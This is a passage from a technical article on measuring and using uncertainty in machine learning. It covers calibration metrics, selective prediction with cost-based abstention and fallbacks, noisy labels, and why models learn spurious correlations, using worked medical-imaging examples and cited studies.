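*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE for every possible data distribution, however large the sample. If a model never gives the same probability twice, the test set has at most one outcome for each value, and cases with nearly equal probabilities may have very different outcome rates. Any estimator therefore has to assume some smoothness in how the outcome rate changes with the predicted probability.

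Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and subtracts each prediction from its outcome (1 or 0). It then multiplies each difference by the next case's difference and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the products average zero. Where the model's probabilities are too high, neighbouring differences tend to both be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can fall far below it if the miscalibration changes sharply between neighbouring probabilities. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted recalibration curve. For ordinary ECE, the estimate is unbiased as long as the curve correctly shows where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, even if the size of the gap is wrong.

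Even an exact ECE would leave out most of what a user wants to know, including how often the model is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for each of Model A's 800 right answers and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of its 200 wrong answers, so its Brier score is 0.16. Model B's is 0.1075.

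The squaring matters. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model gives it a confidence of q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model cannot change the last term, so it does best by setting q equal to p. A scoring rule is called *proper* if the true probability earns the best expected score. Plain distance from the result is not proper. If p is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, but a confidence of 1 has an expected distance of 0.3, so a model would score better by exaggerating its confidence. The log penalty used in training is proper, like the Brier penalty, but it punishes confident errors much more heavily because it has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1.

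The Brier score has three parts, which Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, list as reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For cases grouped by identical confidence, with c_g the confidence and a_g the accuracy in group g, and a the overall accuracy,

Brier = Σ (n_g/n)(c_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g/n)(a_g − a)² + a(1 − a).

The sum with c_g measures calibration (reliability) and is zero for both models. The term a(1 − a) is 0.16 for both, because it depends only on accuracy. The remaining term, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. It is zero for Model A and 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525 for Model B, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

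The Brier score can mislead when it is read as a measure of calibration alone, because it also depends on accuracy. Sinaga and Nair read it this way, describing a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as the worst, and so do others. Suppose Model C is right on 900 of the 1,000 X-rays and gives every answer a confidence of 1. It is overconfident by ten percentage points, and its confidence is no lower on the answers it gets wrong. Its Brier score is still 0.10, slightly better than Model B's, because Model C is more accurate.

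The same caution applies to the results in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state its confidence. A program that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate at 82.7%, scored 0.103. It would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparing a model's score with a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy, is more informative than comparing the scores of models that differ in accuracy.

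### AUROC and the error curve

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The first section used the same quantity, under the name AUC, to compare images with and without pneumonia. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the right answer is in the high-confidence group and the wrong one in the low-confidence group with probability (665/800) × (165/200), or 0.69. Both are in the same group with probability 0.28, so the AUROC is 0.69 + 0.28/2 = 0.83.

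AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and it can fall even when a model improves. Suppose engineers corrected all 165 errors in Model B's low-confidence group and left the confidences unchanged. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 96.5%, but the remaining 35 errors would all have high confidence, and the AUROC would drop to 0.34.

A user who plans to hold back doubtful answers can look at the *curve of error against answer rate*. To draw it, an engineer sorts the cases by confidence, lets the model answer only the most confident share, and records the error rate as that share grows. Model A's curve is flat at 20%. Model B's stays at 5% up to an answer rate of 70%, then climbs to about 16% at 90% and 20% when it answers everything. The area under the curve, which is the error rate averaged over all answer rates, is 0.20 for Model A and 0.075 for Model B. Two curves with the same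 area can cross, so a hospital that must answer 90% of its cases should compare them at 90%.

A model that is right 80% of the time could at best rank all its right answers ahead of its wrong ones, which would give an area of about 0.02. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between real curves and this ideal to five sources: noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model, errors in the ranking, chance variation in the sample, and problems of implementation or distribution shift. No confidence score can remove the limit set by noise in the outcomes. Rabanser (2025) stresses in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking. A correction that changes every confidence but keeps the cases in the same order leaves the curve unchanged.

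One signal from a model can therefore be better calibrated while another ranks its answers better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested several signals on 99 trivia questions, including the probability the model gave when asked afterwards whether its answer was true, and the share of three further answers that agreed with the original. For DeepSeek Flash, agreement had the better ECE (0.064 against 0.133) and Brier score (0.057 against 0.132). The stated probability had the better AUROC (0.920 against 0.765), and its area under the error curve was about a quarter of agreement's. The stated probability averaged 0.78 when accuracy was 0.91, so it was too low overall, but it still ranked the answers usefully, and recalibration could raise it. The model made only nine errors, so these figures are rough.

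### Coverage and width

The coverage of prediction sets and intervals should match its target, but this is easy to achieve with useless intervals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses blood pressure data in which systolic pressure averages 115 mmHg with a standard deviation of 19. If the pressures follow a bell curve, about 90% of them fall between 84 and 147. A program could give that interval to every patient without looking at any measurements and still have about 90% coverage, but the interval would be too wide to be useful. Engineers therefore report width along with coverage and prefer the narrowest intervals that reach the target.

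For diagnoses, the length of the list is the equivalent of width. Suppose that when either model's top choice is wrong, its next choice is right two times in three. Model B can list two diagnoses for its 300 doubtful cases and one for the rest. Its lists then include the true diagnosis for 910 of the 1,000 patients and average 1.3 diagnoses each. Model A doesn't distinguish doubtful cases from the rest, so it must list two diagnoses for every patient.

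The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) combines coverage and width for predicted quantities. For every threshold, such as 120 mmHg, the model's distribution gives a probability that the true value is at or below it. CRPS adds up the Brier penalties of these probabilities over all thresholds. It is proper too, and has the same units as the prediction. Like the Brier score, it rewards accuracy as well, so it alone cannot show whether the intervals have the right coverage.

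### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures assume that the test labels are right. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its answers and gives each a confidence of 0.95, but 10% of the labels are wrong. If the model's answers never match the wrong labels, its measured accuracy will be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and a calibrated model will look overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. Adding test cases with the same rate of wrong labels will make the accuracy estimate more precise but won't correct it.

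*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models, and revised 1,143 of them. On the items whose question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the full text-only test, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. The error also fell for the other six models compared. Some changes were to the questions rather than the answers, so wrong answer keys do not explain the whole difference. The remaining error of 36 suggests that much of the overconfidence was real.

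Medical labels often come from people who disagree. Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that averaging these labels or taking a majority vote may not remove their bias. Suppose a radiologist reports pneumonia in 85% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. In a group where 20% of patients have pneumonia, the radiologist will report it in 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 25%. A model's correct prediction of 20% will then seem too low, and recalibrating the model to the radiologist's labels will make it worse. In an experiment on income data with simulated annotators, a standard recalibration method raised the expected calibration error (ECE), measured against the true labels, from 0.066 to 0.123.

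If the radiologist's two rates are known, the corrected figure is (25% − 10%)/(85% − 10%) = 20%. Hanada and Futami estimate the rates by comparing several annotators, which reduced the ECE to 0.024 in the income experiment. Their method assumes that, for a given true label, annotators err independently of one another and equally often at every predicted probability. Two radiologists who tend to miss the same faint shadows would violate the independence assumption.

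### A comparison on pulse signals

Bench and colleagues tested eight uncertainty techniques, alone and in combination, on signals from photoplethysmography, the optical method that smartwatches use to record the pulse. They used the signals to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings and to estimate blood pressure from 10-second recordings. They ran both tasks with two networks, a simpler one based on AlexNet and a larger residual network. For the measures that need bins, they used 15.

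The table shows part of the atrial fibrillation results for the AlexNet version. Isotonic regression adjusts the model's probabilities using a fitted curve that never falls. Venn-ABERS, which is related to conformal prediction, fits two such curves for each case. *Uncertainty calibration error* (UCE) compares the error rate in each bin with the entropy of the predictions. Lower values are better except for the AUC, which here measures how well the model separates recordings with and without atrial fibrillation.

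| Method | ECE | UCE | Log penalty | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.060 | 1.153 | 0.81 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.880 | 0.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.927 | 0.83 |
| Dropout with isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.734 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.705 | 0.83 |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.739 | 0.81 |

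A different method scores best on each of the three uncertainty measures. Dropout with isotonic regression has the best ECE, the plain ensemble has the best UCE, and the ensemble with isotonic regression has the best log penalty. The conflict between ECE and UCE comes largely from a flaw in UCE, which Bench and colleagues also suspect. When a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.9, its error rate is 0.10. The entropy is 0.47 bits, which the study halves to 0.23 for two-class problems. UCE is based on the difference between these two values, so it shows a gap of 0.13 even though the model is calibrated. The recalibrated methods have UCE scores close to this.

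The low ECEs can be misleading, because every method in the table has a worse log penalty than a program that gave every recording a probability of 0.5. That program would score 0.693 with natural logarithms. A few very confident errors can raise the log penalty this much while barely changing ECE.

The choice of bins mattered little here, since ECE, a version with equal-count bins, and a smoothed version without bins ranked the methods similarly. The test set had 15,377 recordings, enough to keep gaps due to chance small within each bin if the recordings were independent. But they came from only 24 people, five of them without atrial fibrillation, so the results are much weaker evidence about new patients than results from that many independent recordings would be.

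Coverage and CRPS ranked methods differently when Bench and colleagues estimated systolic blood pressure. With the residual network and test patients who also appeared in the training data, conformal prediction on a single network produced intervals that covered 68% of the true pressures, as intended, while dropout covered 74%. But dropout had the better CRPS, 5.99 against 6.62, because its predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 8.4 mmHg instead of 9.3. A clinic would prefer the conformal intervals if it needs a stated coverage, or dropout if it needs the best estimate for each patient.

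Testing on new patients reversed the coverage result. The conformal intervals covered only 59% of the true values, compared with 65% for the same network without conformal prediction and 68% for a plain deep ensemble. Bench and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test patients were too different. The calibration set contained 16,200 recordings but only 45 patients, and many recordings from one person don't capture the variation between people as well as recordings from many people do.

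## How does a system use uncertainty to avoid failures?

An uncertainty estimate prevents errors only if the system acts on it. The usual design is *selective prediction*, in which the system uses a prediction if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. This design needs an estimator that scores each case, a threshold for the score, and a fallback for when the system abstains. For the pneumonia classifier, the estimator could be a deep ensemble, the threshold a confidence of 0.95, and the fallback a radiologist.

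*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, argues that you can't judge a deployment by how often it abstains unless you know how the deferred cases turn out. Suppose Model B from the previous section answers the 700 cases it is confident about and gets 35 wrong, while a radiologist reads the other 300. If the radiologist gets 10% of these harder cases wrong, that adds 30 errors, for a total of 65 in 1,000 cases, compared with 200 for the model alone.

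### When is it worth abstaining?

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1,000, a right answer costs nothing, and a radiologist's review costs 50 and always gives the right diagnosis. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, using it costs (1 − p) × 1,000 on average. The system should answer only if this is less than the cost of abstaining:

(1 − p) × C_error < C_abstain, which is the same as p > 1 − C_abstain/C_error.

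With these costs, the threshold is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. An answer with a 97% chance of being right has an expected cost of 30, so the system should use it. At 90%, the expected cost is 100, so a review is cheaper.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970 and notes that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. Confusing 0.94 with 0.96 changes the decision because the threshold lies between them, but confusing 0.96 with 0.99 does not. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real model supplies.

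Overconfidence can make the system answer cases it should send for review. Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.97 to each X-ray in a group but is right on only 85% of them. The system calculates the expected cost of answering as 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, which is below the review cost of 50, so it answers. The true expected cost is 0.15 × 1,000 = 150, so each answer costs 100 more than a review on average. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed badly when the probability estimates had significant errors. That work proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

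Separate thresholds also make sense when some errors are worse than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. They assumed a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. A prediction of "safe" can be wrong only by missing a warm day, so it should go to the expert if its chance of error is above 1/100, while the threshold for a prediction of "warm" is 1/3.

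Reviewers make mistakes too. If the radiologist is wrong on 2% of the cases, a review costs 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 70, and the threshold falls to 0.93. Yu and colleagues prove that deferring a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. In their test, the reviewer had to be right more than about 93% of the time, so one who was right 90% of the time would have lowered the system's accuracy.

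Yu and colleagues also found that better discrimination doesn't guarantee lower costs. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from six kinds of signal, including ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data. Its AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.869 for plain confidence, but it sent more days to review (44% vs. 31%) and had a higher average daily cost (0.567 vs. 0.416). To apply the 1/100 threshold, it had to estimate very small risks from only 1,195 training cases.

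### Choosing the threshold from data

Engineers can avoid relying on the probabilities by trying several thresholds on labelled held-out cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Gupta (2026) did this in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, using a public collection of 47,837 IT support requests in eight categories. Sending a ticket to the right team cost 0, asking a person to sort it cost 1, and sending it to the wrong team cost 5. With these costs, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.80.

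For a simple statistical classifier, however, a threshold of 0.60 had the lowest cost of the five tried. Raising it to 0.70 increased the cost, so the classifier must have been right on more than 80% of the tickets with confidences between 0.60 and 0.70. Because it was underconfident, a threshold of 0.80 would have sent people many tickets that it could sort correctly. On new tickets, the 0.60 threshold sent roughly a third to a person. It cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of misrouted tickets from 15.3% to 3.5%.

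Abstention helped much less with the language models in the same study. Gupta tested four small models, each with and without examples in the prompt, and the best was right on 47.7% of 1,000 tickets. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini reported a confidence of 1 on every ticket but was right on 46%. Recalibration lowered every score to 0.48, which was close to the model's accuracy, but because the scores were all the same, they still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, seven of the eight setups sent every ticket to a person at the 0.80 threshold, and the eighth answered only 19. Gupta concludes that "abstention does not repair a weak classifier". The prompts did not define the categories, so the models might have done better with fuller instructions.

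### Three tests in computer systems

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) applied selective prediction to three tasks in managing computer systems. The time available for a decision ranged from minutes to microseconds and largely determined which estimators and fallbacks were feasible.

The slowest task was server design. Engineers at Google need to know how much memory bandwidth a planned server will use, since a server with too little will slow down under load. Gohil and colleagues trained six models on data from four types of server. The models' average errors were 6.6% to 8.5% on those types, but 56% to 94% on a fifth type, Amber, that was missing from the training data. The neural network did worst, and even the best model was too inaccurate to be useful.

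They then trained a Bayesian neural network and used the standard deviation of its predictions as the uncertainty. The network was slightly less accurate than the other models on familiar servers and also failed on Amber, but its uncertainty rose sharply there. The table includes a second version, trained on only two server types.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average error | Uncertainty (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
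| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | The same four | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz, Topaz | The same two | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The second version shows that the network did more than flag every new server. Jade and Opal were new to it but similar to the training servers, and its errors and uncertainty on them stayed fairly low. Uncertainty didn't track error exactly, since Opal had higher uncertainty than Jade but lower error. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were few unseen servers and only one was very different from the training data.

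A Bayesian network suited this task because the team was building a new model and could wait up to a minute for an answer. Its uncertainty is measured in gigabytes per second, so a designer can set the threshold at the largest error the design can tolerate. When the uncertainty exceeds that threshold, the designer can drop the configuration or run a detailed simulation, which takes hours. Simulating only flagged configurations saves computation.

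The second task was dividing processor capacity among the parts of an online service. Sinan, an existing machine learning scheduler, does this once a second by predicting response times. It worked well with 50 to 150 users, the range in its training data. With more users, each request returned more posts and took longer, a pattern that was not in that data. The share of requests that missed their response-time target rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450.

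Gohil and colleagues treated Sinan as a fixed model and needed an answer within milliseconds. They chose a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new input. If the resulting interval was wider than 15% of the predicted response time, the system ignored Sinan and used a simple rule that adds capacity when the processors are busy and removes it when they are idle. The rule ran alongside Sinan so that its answer was always ready, because the service cannot go without a decision.

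This reduced missed targets by 2% to 11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4% to 16%, but using it would have meant replacing Sinan entirely. A more cautious version of the simple rule missed the fewest targets, but it used up to three times as much processor capacity. The growing number of users breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs for its coverage guarantee, so the case for using the intervals here rests on the measured improvement.

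In the third task, a small neural network called Heimdall predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond quickly to each request, and redirects the request to a second drive if not. A request typically takes about 100 microseconds, so checking whether the prediction is uncertain must be much faster. A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, and conformal prediction with about 1,000 calibration cases took about 500. With 100 cases, conformal prediction was faster but flagged 99.84% of requests as uncertain. The remaining option, measuring the distance from the input to the centre of the training data, took 7 microseconds.

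The fallback was to send an uncertain request to both drives and use whichever response came first. With straight-line distance, the system flagged about 5% of requests. Average delay fell by 12%, and the delay exceeded by only one request in 1,000 fell by 56%. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between the inputs, reduced these delays by 18% and 57% but flagged about 17% of requests. Gohil and colleagues preferred straight-line distance because it duplicated far fewer requests. But sending a request to two drives can help even when the model is right. Duplicating 5% of requests at random would show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimate, but they compared the system only with duplicating every request or none.

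When a system has time to run any of several uncertainty estimators, the choice of estimator may matter less than the threshold and the fallback. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven uncertainty scores for deciding whether a robot should act or wait. On first-person videos of everyday activities, the other six scores agreed with the entropy of the softmax output on at least 97.8% of decisions when all had the same answer rate (the share of cases in which the system acts). Lowering the answer rate to 10% reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. In a simple simulation, moving straight ahead as the fallback caused many more collisions than waiting.

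### Fallbacks in layers

A system can have several fallbacks, each used when the previous one is unavailable or too uncertain. The cost rule still works if the cost of abstaining includes everything that happens afterwards. Suppose a larger pneumonia model costs 5 to run. It answers 80% of the cases passed to it, and 2% of those answers are wrong, at a cost of 1,000 each. It sends the remaining cases to a radiologist, at a cost of 50 each. Passing it a case then costs 5 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 50 = 31 on average. Because abstaining now costs 31 instead of 50, the small model's threshold should rise from 0.95 to 0.969.

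Layers also protect against failures that have nothing to do with uncertainty. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe fraud detection at the payments company Trustly. The main model needs data from customers' banks, which are sometimes unreachable. The system then works as follows:

1. If some data are missing, it uses a model trained without that group of inputs.
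2. If the model service is slow, it tries again. With a total limit of 300 milliseconds and a limit of 100 per attempt, it has time for three attempts.
3. If none of the models is available, it uses a small model built into the main application.

Accuracy falls with each step down. On a measure that combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alerts that are correct, the models with missing inputs scored up to 9% below the main model, and the built-in model scored 58% below it. But the built-in model handled less than 0.00001% of the volume. Polleti and colleagues point out that preparing for every combination of missing inputs quickly becomes impractical, because three groups of inputs require six fallback models and ten groups require 1,022. They recommend keeping only the few that perform best.

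### Why selective predictors fall short of the ideal

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which is also a chapter of Rabanser's 2025 thesis, compares selective predictors with the ideal from the previous section, which ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a and an answer rate of c, the highest possible accuracy on the answered cases is

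1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

Model B has an overall accuracy of 80%. When it answers 70% of cases, its accuracy on those cases is 95%, and the best possible is 100%. When it answers 80%, its accuracy is 89%, and the best possible is still 100%. When it answers 90%, its accuracy is 84%, and the best possible is 89%. The difference between the best possible accuracy and the model's actual accuracy is the *selective classification gap*, which disappears when the model answers every case.

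The analysis bounds the gap by a sum of terms for the five causes listed in the previous section, and each cause suggests a different remedy. Collecting several labels per case shows roughly how much noise the outcomes contain. In an experiment with Gemma 3, a small language model, the average gap on multiple-choice exam questions was 0.107. When the questions were divided into quarters by how far people and language models agreed, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Some questions in the noisiest quarter may have been difficult rather than ambiguous, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

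If the model is too limited, a more capable one helps. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with the 12-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on the exam questions from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. Gaus and colleagues found a related effect when they trained the same network on different amounts of data. Its uncertainty ranked errors consistently only above a certain accuracy, which ranged from about 33% to 70% across three tasks.

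A capable model can still rank its answers badly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged for all three networks tested. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions can change which cases have the highest confidence. Rabanser's thesis describes an alternative that needs less computation. It compares the network's final answer with those of versions saved during a single training run, and treats frequent disagreement as a reason to abstain.

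Engineers can test for this ranking problem by training a second model to predict the first model's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking could be improved. On CIFAR-100, a second model predicted errors better than confidence did for an ordinary network and a temperature-scaled one, but it gained little over the ensemble's confidence.

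Chance also contributes to the gap, particularly when engineers set the threshold using few cases. If they aim for an answer rate of 80% using 400 held-out cases, the actual rate will typically differ by about two percentage points. Using 1,600 cases would halve that difference.

Distribution shift requires different remedies, such as training on data from the new conditions or detecting the shift. In the experiments, the gap grew as the researchers corrupted photographs more severely. The causes of the gap can overlap, because a more capable model often also ranks its answers better. An engineer should therefore use the analysis to decide what to try first, not to assign each cause an exact share of the gap.

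### Errors without a warning

Selective prediction lowers the error rate only if the system tends to be more uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the answered cases have the same error rate as all the cases together, so using confidence to choose which cases to review is no better than choosing them at random.

A learned association can make this worse. In the first section's example, a shadow led the model to give an Indiana X-ray a 0.91 probability of pneumonia, so a system with a threshold of 0.95 would send it to review. If the shadow were forty times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without, instead of twenty times, the model would give about 0.954 and the system would answer. The correct probability would be about 0.29, so the expected cost of answering would be about 710, compared with 50 for a review.

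Unfamiliar inputs don't always raise uncertainty either. When Gaus and colleagues left some activities out of training, the uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at detecting them. Yu and colleagues added a check that treated any day far from the training data as highly uncertain. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the check flagged every day, so the system sent everything to the expert. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only assuming the expert had unlimited time and made no mistakes. The check also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to water temperature if the inputs themselves look the same.

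To prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence, a system needs information from outside the model. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm it can do. One of its examples is a driverless train that uses a camera model to check whether the doors are clear. A pressure sensor in the door can stop it from closing on a passenger even when the model predicts with full confidence that nobody is there. A second camera model trained on the same data would add less protection, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

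## When does a useful learned association become a spurious one?

Most of the associations a model learns are useful. Hospitals usually take chest X-rays with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff send the beam from front to back, so its direction is evidence of how ill the patient is. A model that uses this evidence can be more accurate, as long as hospitals keep choosing the direction the same way.

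Associations can also help to predict a model's failures. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) ran an image classifier on labelled images kept out of training and marked each answer right or wrong. For each class, they then fitted a linear model to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, using features from CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. The classifier's own features worked less well, because a network that has memorised unusual training images may represent them differently from similar new ones.

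Jain and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted photographs of faces into old and young, using training data that overrepresented older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the linear model flagged as likely errors. They also studied a classifier for effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the X-rays without effusion but 55% of the errors among them. With an overall error rate of 12.6%, that works out at about 18% for front-to-back images and 9% for the others. The linear model identified front-to-back images more consistently than the classifier's own low confidence did.

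This kind of failure prediction also depends on an association. If a hospital bought a portable machine that gave clearer images, the front-to-back direction might stop predicting errors, and engineers would have to refit the linear model.

### Why training favours the wrong feature

A *core feature* is a property of the input that is related to the label wherever the model is used, such as a shadow in the lung when the label is pneumonia. Suppose half of 1,000 training X-rays come from patients with pneumonia. The presence or absence of a shadow matches the label in 80% of cases at every hospital. The presence or absence of a marker in the corner of the image matches it in 95% of the training cases, because the hospital that adds the marker treats most of the pneumonia patients. The table divides the training cases into *groups* that share a label and an attribute, here whether the marker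 is present.

| Group | Cases | Accuracy using the marker | Accuracy using the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 475 | 100% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| No pneumonia, marker | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 475 | 100% | 80% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 0% for the marker and 80% for the shadow. But ordinary training minimises the average penalty, and the marker produces 50 errors while the shadow produces 200. Using both features doesn't help, because when they disagree, the marker is 19-to-1 evidence for its label and the shadow is only 4-to-1 evidence for the other, so the best combined answer still follows the marker. At a new hospital where the marker is unrelated to pneumonia, accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, although the shadow alone would give 80%.

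Networks also tend to prefer simple features to complex ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on images of a small square whose brightness determined the label. The background's brightness agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. On test images where the background carried no information, the network was right 51.1% of the time, close to guessing, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. In another task the label was blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, which a network can recognise only by combining several details. Gender also agreed with the label in 98% of the training images, but worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. The features that determined the label also differed between the two tasks, so the complexity of the spurious feature may not explain the whole difference.

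Large models add a further problem because they can memorise individual training cases. An engineer might try to fix the pneumonia classifier by giving every group equal weight in training, so that each case in the small groups counts 19 times as much as one in the large groups. The marker then has a weighted error of 50% and the shadow 20%, so a small model does best by using the shadow. A large model can reach zero training error either by using the marker and memorising 50 exceptions or by using the shadow and memorising 200. The weights then matter little, because 19 times a penalty close to zero is still close to zero. If training favours the solution with less memorising, the model will use the marker. The memorised cases don't help with new patients, so worst-group accuracy on new X-rays will be close to 0%.

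### Why a larger model can do worse

This explanation comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They generated 3,000 training cases, 90% of them in groups where a spurious attribute matched the label. The core features were much noisier than the spurious ones, and the training penalty weighted every group equally. The best small model had an error rate of 28.5% on its worst group. For very large models, that rate was about 55%, even though their average error was lower.

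Photographs gave similar results. When networks were trained to recognise blond hair, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. On Waterbirds, which combines images of birds with land or water backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model large enough to fit all the training images had an error of at least 42.4%. Without the equal weighting, both small and large models did badly.

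Model size alone did not cause the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues either replaced the spurious features in the generated data with noise or made the groups equal in size, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

They also proved a version of the result for linear classifiers that have many inputs of pure noise. Such inputs let a classifier memorise one case without affecting its answers on others, but each memorised case makes the classifier's weights larger. Training ends at the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit all the training data by a given margin. If a classifier relies on the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights needs to grow only with the number of cases in the small groups. If it relies on the core feature, that size must grow with the total number of cases, because noise makes the core feature inadequate for a fixed share of them.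 When the small groups are small enough, training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. Equal weighting does not change the final classifier.

The proof suggests discarding cases at random until every group is as small as the smallest, though this looks wasteful. In the pneumonia example, this leaves 25 cases per group. A model that used the marker would then have to memorise 50 of the 100 remaining cases, while one that used the shadow would have to memorise only 20. On the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the data and trained a large network on it. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data, and the average errors were almost the same.

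Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments support the part of this account about memorising. Seven of their nine networks classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest groups, but their worst-group accuracies on test images were only 1% to 42%. All nine had the same architecture, so the experiments do not test the effect of size.

A model's earlier training also matters. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on general text before being adapted to a task. On HANS, which tests whether a model treats shared words as a sign that one sentence implies another, BERT was right 52.4% of the time and RoBERTa 74.5%. But in recognising toxic online comments, RoBERTa had a lower worst-group accuracy than BERT, at 55.7% against 59.0%. Better general training seems to have weakened the reliance on shared words, but not the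 association between toxicity and mentions of demographic groups.

### Finding the cue

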